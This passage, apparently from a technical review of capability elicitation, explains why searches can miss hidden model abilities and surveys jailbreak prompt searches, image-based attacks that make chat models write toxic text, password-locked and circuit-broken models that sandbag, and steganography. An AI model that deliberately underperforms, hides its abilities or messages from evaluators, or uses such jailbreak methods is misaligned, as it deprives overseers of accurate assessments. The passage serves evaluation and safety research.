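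Geisler and colleagues used this objective to search for jailbreak prompts, with a second language model judging how harmful each response was. It roughly doubled the success rate on Llama 3 8B compared with targeting a fixed opening phrase. Against one published defence, success rose from 2% to 50%. The search algorithm was otherwise the same, so about half of the earlier failures against that defence evidently came from targeting the fixed phrase. However, the search cut responses off at 128 tokens, and the judge scored only harm. Judging competence requires telling good work from bad, and Nikolić and colleagues question whether language models have enough expertise to judge dangerous answers. An automatic check of correctness, where one exists, avoids this problem.

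Held-out tasks are still necessary. An optimizer that tries 143 prompts, each suggesting a different three-digit prime, will eventually earn a reward for factoring 64,777, even though the search, rather than the model, did most of the factoring.

The larger difficulty is that the model learns nothing from this method until it succeeds at least once. If every sampled response gets a reward of zero, the estimated gradient is also zero. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing all of the first 1,000. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a run in which the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. The run used a method that trains the model on differences in reward within a group of attempts, and there were no differences because every attempt failed.

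The guide attributes the flat reward to a task far beyond the model's ability. That may be right, but the reward would also be flat if the model had the ability and never produced outputs that showed it. Greenblatt and colleagues built such a case with a password-locked model that produced random tokens whenever the password was missing. Reinforcement learning without the password could not recover the ability, because the model made no good attempts to reinforce.

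One remedy is to give the method some successful examples to start from. Geisler and colleagues mixed ready-made harmful responses into the samples because early attempts rarely succeeded on their own. Doing the same in a capability evaluation requires someone to already have a correct solution, which brings back the risk of leakage.

Other methods try to reward progress before the final success. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested three of them on a small language model. The task was to find the path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the tip of one of its ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model never found the path at first, and neither ordinary reinforcement learning nor any of the three methods changed that.

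One of these methods scored each step by completing the solution from that point many times and counting the successes. No completion succeeded, so every score was zero. Another method used a second model to complete the solutions. When Prakash and Buvanesh supplied one that could already solve 65% or 85% of the problems, the scores looked useful, but the model being trained often ended up repeating characters. The third method, which encouraged varied attempts, didn't produce a success either.

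Mixing in an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, solved the problem without any change to the training algorithm. Graphs with only two branches, or with branches only two nodes long, did not help, apparently because the model learned shortcuts that worked only on them. This was one small model on an artificial task, but it shows that a long run of zeros can end once the training tasks change. (Whether such training reveals an ability or teaches one is a separate question.)

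For a long software task, an evaluator might likewise reward milestones such as locating the bug, but would need to know which milestones matter. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning in general, found that adding rewards could lower the success rate, and that leading methods for finding subgoals missed subgoals that earned no reward.

### Strategies that people would not demonstrate

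Target texts and milestones usually come from people, whose strategies may not suit the model. Redwood Research cites RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks on which AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did. Using a human solution as the target would reward the model for checking its work less often than suits it. The target premise then fails, because a model that is very good at the task in its own way may give the human solution a low probability.

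Greenblatt and colleagues saw something similar when they trained password-locked models to explain mistakes in code. The models had the ability throughout, but training on good explanations written by GPT-4 never brought them up to the level they reached with the password, probably because they could not imitate those explanations well. Training on answers from the policy they had learned to follow with the password brought them very close to that level.

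Reinforcement learning can in principle find strategies that nobody demonstrated, but only if the model tries them. Redwood Research gives the example of steganography, which means hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. There are many ways to do it, a model may be much better at some than others, and people may be unable to guess which. It suggests having people, or a model trained to imitate them, propose strategies and then checking that the model carries them out competently. This widens the search to any strategy a person would suggest, but may still leave out the one the model is best at.

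## Why a search can miss a capability that is there

Even a well-chosen surrogate J helps only if the optimizer can find the points where J is high. The optimization premise assumes that it can. This assumption is false if the optimizer follows its gradients to a poor point and stops there, or if the search space S is so large that the optimizer never comes near a good point.

### Local optima and flat regions

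Most gradient searches are versions of gradient ascent. The algorithm starts at some point x, computes the gradient of J there and takes a small step in the direction in which J rises fastest:

new x = x + η ∇J(x),

where η, the step size, controls how far it moves. It repeats this from each new point until J stops rising.

A function is concave if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes above the graph. Gradient ascent, which takes small uphill steps, reliably leads towards the highest value of a concave function from any start, because the function has no lesser peaks. The scores that neural networks compute are not concave, so maximizing them is a nonconvex problem. Gradient ascent can then stop at a local optimum, a point that scores higher than those nearby but lower than some point farther away. It can also start in a flat region, where the gradient is zero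 and gives no direction.

Suppose a score has a peak of 0.4 at x = 0.2 and a peak of 0.9 at x = 0.8, with the lowest point between them at x = 0.5. Every search that starts to the left of 0.5 ends at the lower peak. The usual remedy is to restart from random points. The starting points that lead to a given peak are called its basin of attraction. If the basin takes up a share p of the space, n independent random starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Here p is 0.5, so ten restarts would all miss the higher peak about once in a thousand times.

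Restarts help much less when the basin is narrow. Consider this score for x between 0 and 1:

s(x) = max(0, 1 − 100|x − 0.73|).

The function being maximized equals 1 at x = 0.73, falls linearly to 0 at 0.72 and 0.74, and is 0 everywhere else. Outside this 0.02-wide interval, the gradient is zero and the search never moves. A random start lands inside the interval 2% of the time, so 50 random starts all miss with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. Bringing that below 5% would take 149 starts. Even a start inside the interval can fail if the steps are too long. The slope there is 100, so a step size of 0.001 moves the search from 0.725 to 0.825, back in the flat region.

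A random start is less likely to land on a peak when many numbers have to be right at once. If the peak is 0.02 wide in each of ten dimensions and the score is flat elsewhere, a random start lands on it about once in 10¹⁷ tries. The embedding of a single token often has thousands of dimensions.

These examples are unfavourable to search. Training a neural network is also a nonconvex search, over billions of weights, and it would rarely work if most of the landscape were flat. But a failed search doesn't show which kind of landscape it was in. Fifty starts that all miss the peak of s(x) give the same result as they would for a function that is zero everywhere.

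### Gradient masking

A model's gradients can also be useless to an optimizer, by design or by accident, even though successful inputs exist. Researchers call this gradient masking. One easy way to produce it is to have an image classifier output only its chosen label, without probabilities. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, because most slight changes to the image don't change the label, but the classifier still has all the same adversarial examples.

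In 2018, Uesato and colleagues tested five published defences for image classifiers. They tried the kind of attack used in earlier evaluations on each defence, then another that they expected to work better against it or to reveal hidden weaknesses.

| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier kind of attack | Accuracy after the further attack |
|---|---|---|
| A second network cleans the image first | 75% | 0% |
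| An optimizer makes the image more like the training data | 75% | under 10% |
| The classifier resizes and pads the image at random | 36% | under 1% |
| JPEG compression removes fine detail | 15% | 0% |
| The developer trains the classifier on adversarial examples | 47% | just under 47% |

The rows come from two sets of images, so they can't be used to rank the defences. But the drop within each row shows how misleading a failed attack can be. In capability terms, the attack in the first row found successes on 25% of the tasks, although they existed on all of them.

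The network that cleans images has good gradients, but the earlier evaluation did not use them. It instead tested the defense with altered images that had fooled the undefended classifier. Following the gradient through both the cleaning network and the classifier reduced accuracy to zero.

In the second row, the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the many steps of an optimization process. If each of 100 steps passes on 90% of the gradient, less than 0.003% is left at the end. Uesato and colleagues avoided this problem with a method that needs no gradients. It nudges every pixel up or down at random, measures the score, then measures it again with all the nudges reversed. The difference shows which of the two helped, and the average over many such pairs gives a direction to move in. The method is slow, and Uesato and colleagues suspect that a run with even more computation would have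 found more adversarial examples. The same method also defeated JPEG compression, which has no usable gradient.

The last row is counterevidence, because against the classifier trained on adversarial examples, the gradient attack failed and the gradient-free method succeeded on only 0.2% of images. Uesato and colleagues call this far from conclusive, but it fits other evidence that gradient attacks come close to the best possible result on ordinary image classifiers. They had also predicted, from how each defence works, that the first four would hide adversarial examples and the fifth would not. They chose the five defences themselves, so their five correct predictions are not a fair test of how well such reasoning works in general.

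Training can mask a model's gradients unintentionally. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers trained against a weak one-step attack learned to mask their gradients. A developer who trains a language model to resist the evaluator's search algorithm could likewise defeat the search without removing the capability.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend a simple check. A method with access to gradients has more information than one without, so it should nearly always do better. If a gradient-free attack does better, this is strong evidence of masking. They also advise checking that twice as many steps do not find more successes, and that the attack eventually succeeds every time as the permitted alterations grow. An evaluator can apply all of these checks to a capability search. They catch broken searches, but a search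 that passes them may still have missed something. (Hiding a known solution and seeing whether the search finds it is a more direct check.)

### Attacks compared with exact solutions

A stronger attack shows that an earlier one was weak, but not how much the stronger attack itself missed. To measure that, researchers need the true optimum, which they can compute for some small networks using methods that account for every permitted change.

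In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested a gradient attack on networks with fewer than 100 hidden units that read handwritten digits. The attack looked for the smallest alteration to an image that would make the network give a chosen wrong answer, and a proof program then found the smallest one that exists. On average, the attack's alterations were roughly 6.6% to 13% larger than necessary, depending on the network and on how the researchers measured size. These figures cover only the cases the proof program finished, which were between 38 and 81 out of 90 for three of the four combinations of network and size measure. They exclude the fourth combination, for which the program finished only six cases, too few to draw a conclusion from.

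Many misses were larger than the average, with the best alteration 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack had found, because the gradient at first led away from it. Gradient descent could find the best alteration after a small push in the right direction, but only someone who already knew that alteration could choose the direction, and random pushes helped little. If the attack did badly on an image for one wrong answer, it often did badly for others, so an evaluator should not treat ten failed searches on related targets as ten independent pieces of evidence.

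Even a 13% gap can decide the result, because a capability claim has a threshold. Suppose the limit is 0.20 and the smallest alteration that works has size 0.19. If the attack finds only one of size 0.21, it fails even though a working alteration exists within the limit.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, counted failures of this sort. For larger digit classifiers, of about 4,800 units, they determined for every test image whether any permitted alteration would cause an error, and compared the results with those of a strong gradient attack. The last column of the table leaves out images the classifier got wrong without alteration, since finding those errors takes no search.

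| Largest change allowed per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) | Error rate the attack found | True error rate | Share of successes missed, where an alteration was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

The attack did worse as the search space grew. Part of this trend may come from the classifiers, because each row uses one trained for that size of change. Tjeng and colleagues also found that the attack was far more likely to miss a successful change when the smallest one was only just within the limit.

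These networks are tiny, and their inputs vary smoothly. Nobody can compute the true optimum for a large language model over all its prompts, so no comparable figures exist for the searches used to argue that such a model lacks a capability. There is little reason to expect smaller gaps in language models, and text adds another difficulty.

### Why text is harder to search

A token cannot be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. To get a gradient anyway, search algorithms represent each position in the prompt as a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the entry for the token present is 1 and the others are 0. The gradient then estimates how the score would change if the prompt moved a tiny distance towards each possible replacement.

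A real replacement moves all the way from the old token, at z = 0, to the new one, at z = 1. If the score changes by 3z − 4z² along the way, the slope at z = 0 is 3, so the gradient predicts a gain of 3, but the completed swap lowers the score by 1. For another token the change might be −z + 3z², in which case the gradient predicts a loss of 1, but the completed swap raises the score by 2.

The algorithm can therefore use the gradient only to choose candidate swaps, which it must then test by running the model. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes how the widely used Greedy Coordinate Gradient algorithm does this. It computes the gradient for all possible replacements, picks a position in the prompt at random, draws candidates from the replacements with the best estimates, runs the model on each resulting prompt and keeps the best prompt. If a useful swap has a poor estimate,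 as in the second example, the algorithm probably won't test it.

An evaluator could avoid this by trying every single-token swap. A ten-token prompt has 502,560 of them if the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, as in OpenAI's early model GPT-2. Testing them all would take a lot of computation for one step, but it is feasible. Even then, the prompt may be a local optimum, where no single swap helps but two together would. For example, a model might respond only to a two-word password, with neither word having any effect alone. There are about 114 billion ways to change two tokens of the prompt at once.

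Cardoso and colleagues ran into local optima when searching for prompts that strongly activate a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. This is a simpler goal than completing a task. With Greedy Coordinate Gradient, success depended heavily on the starting prompt, and parallel searches often ended with very different scores. Their own method therefore keeps several groups of prompts separate, so that a prompt that scores well early does not dominate the whole search.

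Results from 2026 are mixed on how much gradients help with text. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ranked gradient methods first when all methods used the same amount of compute, but found that a method using random numbers in place of gradients matched the standard gradient method. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) found gradient-free search clearly better. An evaluator should probably run both kinds of search. Access to gradients is, by itself, a weak reason to believe that a prompt search came close to the optimum.

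### How much of the space a search covers

A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. Running a model on all of them at a billion prompts a second would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years. A search that tries 512 token swaps in each of 500 rounds runs the model on 256,000 of them.

An optimizer can cover a very large space if each result rules out many points it hasn't tried. For example, someone guessing a whole number between 1 and 10⁴⁷ can always find it within 157 guesses if they are told "higher" or "lower" after each one. If they are told only "wrong", each guess rules out just one number. Searching for a password can be like this second case. If a model responds only to a particular sequence of ten random tokens, and not to one with nine of them right, a failed guess implies almost nothing about the remaining sequences.

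Random testing allows a definite statement about untried points. Suppose an evaluator draws n prompts independently from some distribution and none of them brings out the capability. Let p be the prevalence, the probability that a prompt from this distribution works. The chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest prevalence that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

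(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After a million failed trials, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the prevalence p is below 3 in a million. This means that if p were 3 in a million or more, all million trials would fail at most 5% of the time.

At a rate of three successes in a million, a widely used model would still show the capability about 3,000 times in a billion uses with prompts drawn from the same distribution. If the evaluator drew the million prompts evenly from all ten-token prompts, the bound also allows up to 3 × 10⁴¹ prompts that work. Random testing is very unlikely to reveal a rare success. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random tests of a system that fails once in a billion times have just under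 a 0.1% chance of showing a failure.

The rule does not apply to the steps of a gradient search, because each step depends on the one before. It does apply to independent restarts, where p is the share of starting points from which the search would succeed. After 50 failed restarts, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 6% for this share. The narrow peak of s(x) has a basin of 2%, well below that limit, so the failed restarts do not rule it out.

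The bound also holds only for prompts from the distribution that the evaluator tested, and attackers choose theirs differently. If the evaluator knows how often each prompt occurs in the tests and among attackers, they can reweight the results, so that a prompt a hundred times more common among attackers counts a hundred times. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) calculate how many tests the evaluator needs for an accurate estimate for each of m known groups of users. The number grows in proportion to m if the groups' prompts do not overlap, but only with the logarithm of m if they overlap enough. Reweighting cannot help with an attacker whose prompts never appear in the tests.

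### Estimating what repeated searches have not found

An evaluator who restarts a search many times also learns how often the runs end at the same place. If 50 runs all end at the same four optima, there are probably few others that are easy to reach, but if nearly every run ends somewhere new, there are probably many more.

In the 1980s, the mathematicians Boender and Rinnooy Kan turned this idea into formulas. Suppose n searches have found w different optima. The estimated total number of optima is

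w(n − 1) / (n − w − 2),

and the expected share of the space that lies in the basins of undiscovered optima is

w(w + 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If 50 searches find four optima, the estimated total is about 4.5, and the undiscovered basins take up about 0.8% of the space. If they find 30 optima, the estimated total is about 82, and the undiscovered basins take up 38%.

The formulas assume that the starting points are independent and spread evenly over the space, that each search ends at one of a finite number of optima, and that the evaluator can tell when two searches have ended at the same one. The method is also Bayesian. Before any search has run, it treats every total number of optima as equally likely and, for a given total, every division of the space into basins as equally likely.

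If there are only a few optima, that last assumption makes very small basins improbable before any search is run. In the s(x) example, if the flat region counts as a single optimum and 50 searches all end there, the formula gives an expected share of undiscovered basins of 0.08%. The true share is 2%, about 25 times as much. All 50 searches end in the flat region in 36% of attempts.

For text, the method may give no answer. Two searches over long prompts will rarely end with the same tokens. If all 50 searches end at different prompts, w equals n and the first formula returns a negative number, because the data put no limit on the number of optima. Evaluators could count similar prompts as one, but the result would then depend on how they define similar.

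Even when all the assumptions hold, the formulas estimate the number of undiscovered optima and the size of their basins, but not their height. Showing that a model lacks a capability requires an upper limit on that height, because an undiscovered basin that covers 0.8% of the space could belong to a prompt with a perfect score.

### What black-box tests cannot certify

Wu and colleagues prove that a better choice of tests cannot, in general, overcome these limits, at least for capabilities that consist of following a rule on every input, such as correct arithmetic.

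They model the system under test as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations, that takes n bits (zeros and ones) and outputs a single bit. Let an output of 1 mean that the model does something dangerous on that input. (Wu and colleagues let it mean an error, which makes no difference to the mathematics.) The evaluator can submit any inputs, choose each one in light of earlier answers, and use randomness, but cannot look inside the circuit. The goal is to estimate the number of inputs with output 1, to within M. The theorem says that no method with at most T queries can do this with a success rate of at least 2/3 on every circuit, even if the circuits are small, as long as

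T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ⁻².

The proof compares a circuit that always outputs 0 with one that outputs 1 only on a hidden run of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs, when the inputs are read as binary numbers. Suppose a fair coin toss decides which circuit the evaluator gets, and the run is placed at random. By the inequality, the chance that any of the evaluator's queries lands in the run is at most 1/4. If none does, every answer is 0 for either circuit, so the evaluator must give the same estimate for both. That estimate can't be within M of both true counts, 0 and 2M + 1, so it is wrong for at least one of the circuits. The probability of a wrong estimate is therefore at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8, which is more than the 1/3 allowed.

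With 40-bit inputs and M = 1,000, for example, even 137 million queries are too few for any method to distinguish reliably between a circuit with no dangerous inputs and one with 2,001 of them. The circuit that hides them is simple, because it only has to check whether a number lies between two limits. The number of queries can even exceed the number of bits needed to write down the whole circuit.

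Despite the theorem, finite tests can certify some systems. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which output 1 when an odd number of certain chosen input bits are 1. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator already knows that the system computes some parity function, the chance that a wrong one would pass 20 random tests is about one in a million. This works because the evaluator knows how the system's behavior on the tested inputs relates to its behavior on all the others. Nobody has established such a link for large language models. The impossibility proof also covers circuits, not language models, though Wu and colleagues expect similar results to hold for neural networks.

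Reading the weights removes the assumption on which the proof depends. The two circuits give the same answers to the queries, but they are built differently, and the one with the hidden run contains the run's two limits. An evaluator who can inspect the circuit therefore has the information needed, but working out the output for every input is still difficult. Carlini, Katz and colleagues note that exact verification of neural networks like the ones they studied is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

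A gradient search makes little use of the extra information. If a network's output is constant outside a hidden region, an optimizer that computes only the output and its gradient gets the same output and a zero gradient at every point it tries outside that region. Wu and colleagues' argument then applies almost unchanged, even though the evaluator has all the weights.

An evaluator could make better use of white-box access to s(x) by reading from the formula that the peak is at 0.73. The evaluator could also have the optimizer maximize the inner quantity 1 − 100|x − 0.73| instead of s(x), which is zero wherever this quantity is negative. The inner quantity increases towards 0.73 from every starting point, so a single search with small enough steps comes close to the peak. In a language model with billions of weights, the evaluator would first have to find which inner quantity to maximize.

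## Searching over activations and weights instead of inputs

An evaluator who doesn't know which internal quantity to maximize can let the optimizer change the model's internals directly. The evaluator runs the model on a prompt, alters the activations at some layer and lets the remaining layers finish the computation. Activations can change by any amount, so gradient ascent applies to them without the guesswork that token swaps require.

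*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) uses this method to make models more robust against failures that developers have no examples of. The method is also attractive for capability evaluations because a proof about activations can cover every possible input.

### A larger space that contains the real one

Take a single question and a single layer. A prompt p produces a list of numbers h(p) at that layer, and the later layers turn this list into a score, g(h(p)). Let R be the set of all lists that real prompts produce, and let H be any set that contains the whole of R. The best point of H is then at least as good as the best point of R:

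max u(p) over all prompts = max g(h) over R ≤ max g(h) over H.

H is a relaxation of R, meaning a larger search space that contains R and is easier to work with. If someone proves that g stays below 0.3 everywhere in H, no prompt can score 0.3 or more, including prompts nobody has thought of. A model produces new activations with every token it writes, so for a long answer H has to contain the activations from every step.

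Gradient ascent doesn't supply such a proof, because maximizing g is still a nonconvex problem. Suppose the best prompt scores 0.5 and the best point of H scores 0.9. The search might find a point that scores 0.3, which underestimates the best prompt, or one that scores 0.7, which overestimates it. An evaluator who sees only the result cannot tell which. A proof needs a method that bounds g over all of H.

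The result can be too high because H also contains states that no prompt produces. In a model with 4,096 activations per token at each layer, a twenty-token prompt produces 81,920 numbers per layer. Real prompts produce only isolated points in this 81,920-dimensional space, but the optimizer can move anywhere in it. If it succeeds at a point far from any that real prompts produce, that success may not be evidence about real use.

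The last layer is the extreme case. Only a short calculation separates its activations from the next token, so the optimizer can set them to produce any target token, including the correct answer to a question the model has no way of solving. When the optimizer edits an earlier layer, the model computes more of the answer itself.

Requiring the same edit for every question limits leakage, as it does with prompts, but it weakens the inequality. A real prompt usually changes the activations differently for each question, so a fixed edit may not reproduce its effect. The evaluator therefore has to trade off covering every prompt against limiting the leakage of answers.

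### How large a change to allow

A common choice of H is the set of all states within some distance r of the state an ordinary prompt produces. Suppose the layer has only one activation, h, which is 0 under the ordinary prompt, and the score is 0.2h for h between 0 and 5. Other real prompts can raise h to at most 2, so the best prompt scores 0.4.

With r = 1, the best score in H is 0.2, so even a perfect search would give an upper bound that a real prompt exceeds. With r = 5, the best score is 1, which is a correct but useless upper bound. The right choice is r = 2, but to pick it, an evaluator would need to know how far real prompts can move the activation. Recording the activations on a million ordinary prompts would help, but it would miss a rare trigger that moves the activation farther than any of those prompts did.

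Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measured how large a change a hidden ability can require. They worked with password-locked models, whose activations they recorded with and without the password. The difference between the two averages gives a direction v, which they scaled to length 1. The position of a state h along this direction is the number hᵀv. In one small model it was about −28 without the password and +68 with it. They then edited the activations by the rule

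h → h − (hᵀv)v + tv,

which replaces the position along v with a chosen value t and leaves everything else as it was.

As t moved from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low at first, rose steeply about 61% of the way along, and then levelled off. An evaluator who had capped the edit at 40% of the distance would have seen almost no sign of the ability, even though a real prompt with the password produces the full change.

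At the other extreme, Kuratov and colleagues showed that a single unrestricted input vector can make a model reproduce more than a thousand tokens of chosen text, so a search with that much freedom will succeed on nearly any model. A large edit can also fail by damaging the model. Le and colleagues recovered the whole gap between the locked and unlocked accuracy of a Llama-3-8B model by editing five well-chosen layers, but only 45% of it by editing every layer in the range they studied. Enlarging the search space H cannot lower the best result it contains, but it adds many bad points along with the good ones.

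### Text and images compared

In a 2023 study of aligned models, Carlini and colleagues compared a search over text with a continuous search on closely related models. The aim was to make a chat model write a given toxic phrase after a harmless conversation. For the text search, two white-box algorithms could each choose up to 30 tokens. The better one succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on a chat model called LLaMA when the chosen tokens came after the user's question. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to avoid such output, the two algorithms succeeded 0% to 8% of the time.

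That could have meant that Vicuna was robust or that the algorithms were weak. Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that also accept images. These models convert an image into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings and process them along with the text. Pixels vary almost continuously, and the vectors don't have to match any real token. The search started from random noise, took at most 500 steps and succeeded every time on all four models. One of the models, Mini GPT-4, feeds its image vectors into Vicuna with Vicuna's original weights.

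The image search is enough for an evaluator to conclude that users can make Mini GPT-4 produce toxic output, because any user can upload an image. For Vicuna on its own, the search is a relaxation, so it shows that some input vectors lead to toxic output but not that any sequence of tokens does. Carlini and colleagues conjecture that such sequences exist and that better text searches will find them. They support this with a separate test where solutions were known to exist, in which the text algorithms also missed most of them.

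The contrast is good evidence that a text search can fail because tokens are hard to search over. It is weaker evidence that a continuous search would reveal a difficult skill, because the targets were short phrases that any language model can write.

### Unlocking abilities by fine-tuning

Weights are also continuous, and most evaluators who search inside a model search over weights. If the evaluator can combine any weight change with any prompt, the search space includes every prompt to the original model, because the weight change can be zero. But nobody tries every prompt, so evaluators fine-tune on a few examples with ordinary prompts and hope that this brings out whatever an unknown prompt would.

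Greenblatt and colleagues built their password-locked models to test this hope. Each model imitated a much weaker one unless it was given the password. They fine-tuned each model without the password, then compared its accuracy with the accuracy it reached when given the password. Because they knew what the model could do, they could measure the search gap. The main tasks were writing code, solving competition math problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. The locked models had about seven billion weights.

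On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because a full solution carries more information than a single letter and is harder to memorise.

The effect also spread beyond the training examples. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics unlocked the others, and fine-tuning often unlocked abilities that had a different password. Fine-tuning worked much less well when the demonstrations came from a kind of problem on which the model had never been locked, so an evaluator can't rely on fine-tuning on a safe task to unlock a dangerous one.

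Reinforcement learning often worked when good demonstrations were missing but answers could be checked. In one version, the model answered 640 problems in each of 50 rounds and trained on 64 of its best answers after each round. This and a similar method recovered most of the ability to write code and explain errors. They did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to learn from.

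Fine-tuning may undo these locks so easily because fine-tuning put them there. To test this objection, Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an artificial task, with the lock in place from the start. Fine-tuning still unlocked these models, but it took two to four times as many demonstrations. This partly answers the objection, though the models had only 18 million weights. Greenblatt and colleagues add that their larger models may have been easy to unlock because most had just been trained to do the task well. A model with a naturally hidden ability would not have had that training.

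In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on locked models, using multiple-choice questions and code generation. They also made a harder kind of test model with circuit-breaking, which is training that disrupts the model's internal representations whenever the password is absent. According to Le and colleagues' summary, prompting and fine-tuning succeeded and steering failed. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked, so Hofstätter and colleagues recommended it.

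The auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues gave similar results for models that a hostile team had prepared. Two of the five models underperformed by imitating a smaller model, Cedar on a wide range of tasks and Oak only on computer-hacking exercises. For each task, the investigators trained the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem. Cedar then scored higher than it did when given its password. The investigators ran out of time before they could train Oak on the hacking exercises, but when the researchers did this after the game, Oak's accuracy rose by 35 percentage points.

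One demonstration was therefore enough to elicit the full performance of both models, provided it came from the task under test. Training on a science question also raised Cedar's accuracy on the hacking exercises by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks did nothing for its hacking. Other methods did worse still:

- Training the models to comply with harmful requests stopped them from refusing, but did not raise the performance of either one.
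- Adding random noise to the weights sometimes raised accuracy, but also did so when the password had already unlocked the model.

Harmless models sometimes improved too. A single demonstration raised one harmless model's score by 10 points on difficult science questions, and the smaller comparison model's score by 10 points on reasoning tasks. A jump in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model was sandbagging. This matters less for an inability argument, where the evaluator wants the highest score regardless of why the earlier one was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train on the evaluated task anyway, to remove sandbagging they may be unable to detect. However, both underperforming models came from the same Llama model, and others may not respond as readily to a single demonstration.

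### Recovering abilities from activations

Steering failed in *The Elicitation Game*, but that turned out to depend on the method. The researchers added a vector to the activations, which may leave the model short of the point where the ability appears. Le and colleagues instead set the activations' position along v to the value it has when the password is present. They tested this on eleven locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, editing up to five layers in each. The edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between locked and unlocked accuracy on new multiple-choice questions, while edits in a random direction recovered none of it. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%.

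Setting the position to zero, which amounts to deleting the signal, recovered from 6% to 101% of the gap, because zero is past the threshold in some models and short of it in others. Le and colleagues also tried their method on locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released. It recovered 99% and 94% of the gap on two Mistral models but only 44% on a Gemma model.

A few pairs of examples, with and without the password, were enough to find the direction. A direction found on grade-school science questions also unlocked answers about hazardous biology, so it seems to represent the withholding rather than the subject. But it depends on how the withholding came about. A direction taken from a model prompted to underperform recovered almost none of the hidden performance in a model trained to underperform.

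The main limitation is that Le and colleagues took the target value t from the model's activations with the password present. An evaluator can record those activations only if they know the password, in which case they could simply type it. When Le and colleagues estimated the direction on a safe task without using the password, they recovered only about 28% of the gap on a dangerous task.

The method failed on circuit-broken models that Le and colleagues made themselves. The edit left accuracy slightly lower than before, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. The models still had the ability, since the password restored nearly all of it. An evaluator without the password could have searched both the activations and the weights and wrongly concluded that the models lacked the ability.

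In a circuit-broken model from Hofstätter and colleagues, the edit seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues compared only the probabilities of the answer letters. That figure was misleading. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and coherent answers recovered 35% of the gap.

The method is also less well tested on longer answers. It recovered 92% to 105% of the gap on three models specialised in writing code, but 39% on a general one. Le and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to underperform when the prompt suggested an evaluation. The edit worked on these models when the answer was a single letter, but failed in three of four usable training runs when the model wrote its answer out. Nobody has tested it on models that sandbag without having been trained or instructed to.

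Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, found a way to elicit hidden capability without the password. They studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. Some heads tend to vary together from question to question, and these links weakened when a prompt told the model to underperform. Switching off the heads that had lost the most links raised Mistral-24B's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 24% to 53%, while switching off random heads did not help. The researchers do not claim that the weaker links cause the underperformance.

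For models with a trained-in lock, they needed another source of honest behaviour, so they began the model's answer with a phrase that committed it to answering correctly. This brings out part of the hidden ability. They used the resulting activations to choose the heads, then trained a small number of new parameters at those heads. The table shows accuracy on four models of the kind used in *The Elicitation Game*. "Base" and "instruct" are two versions of the same Mistral model. Figures for the training methods are averaged over five runs.

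| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Opening phrase supplied | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Training parameters at the chosen heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

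None of these methods is reliable on all four models. An evaluator whose only method was fine-tuning all the weights would have reported 18% for a model that reaches 51% with five solved examples in its prompt. Evaluators should therefore search over prompts as well as inside the model, using several methods, and report the highest score that holds up on new questions.

### When fine-tuning fails or misleads

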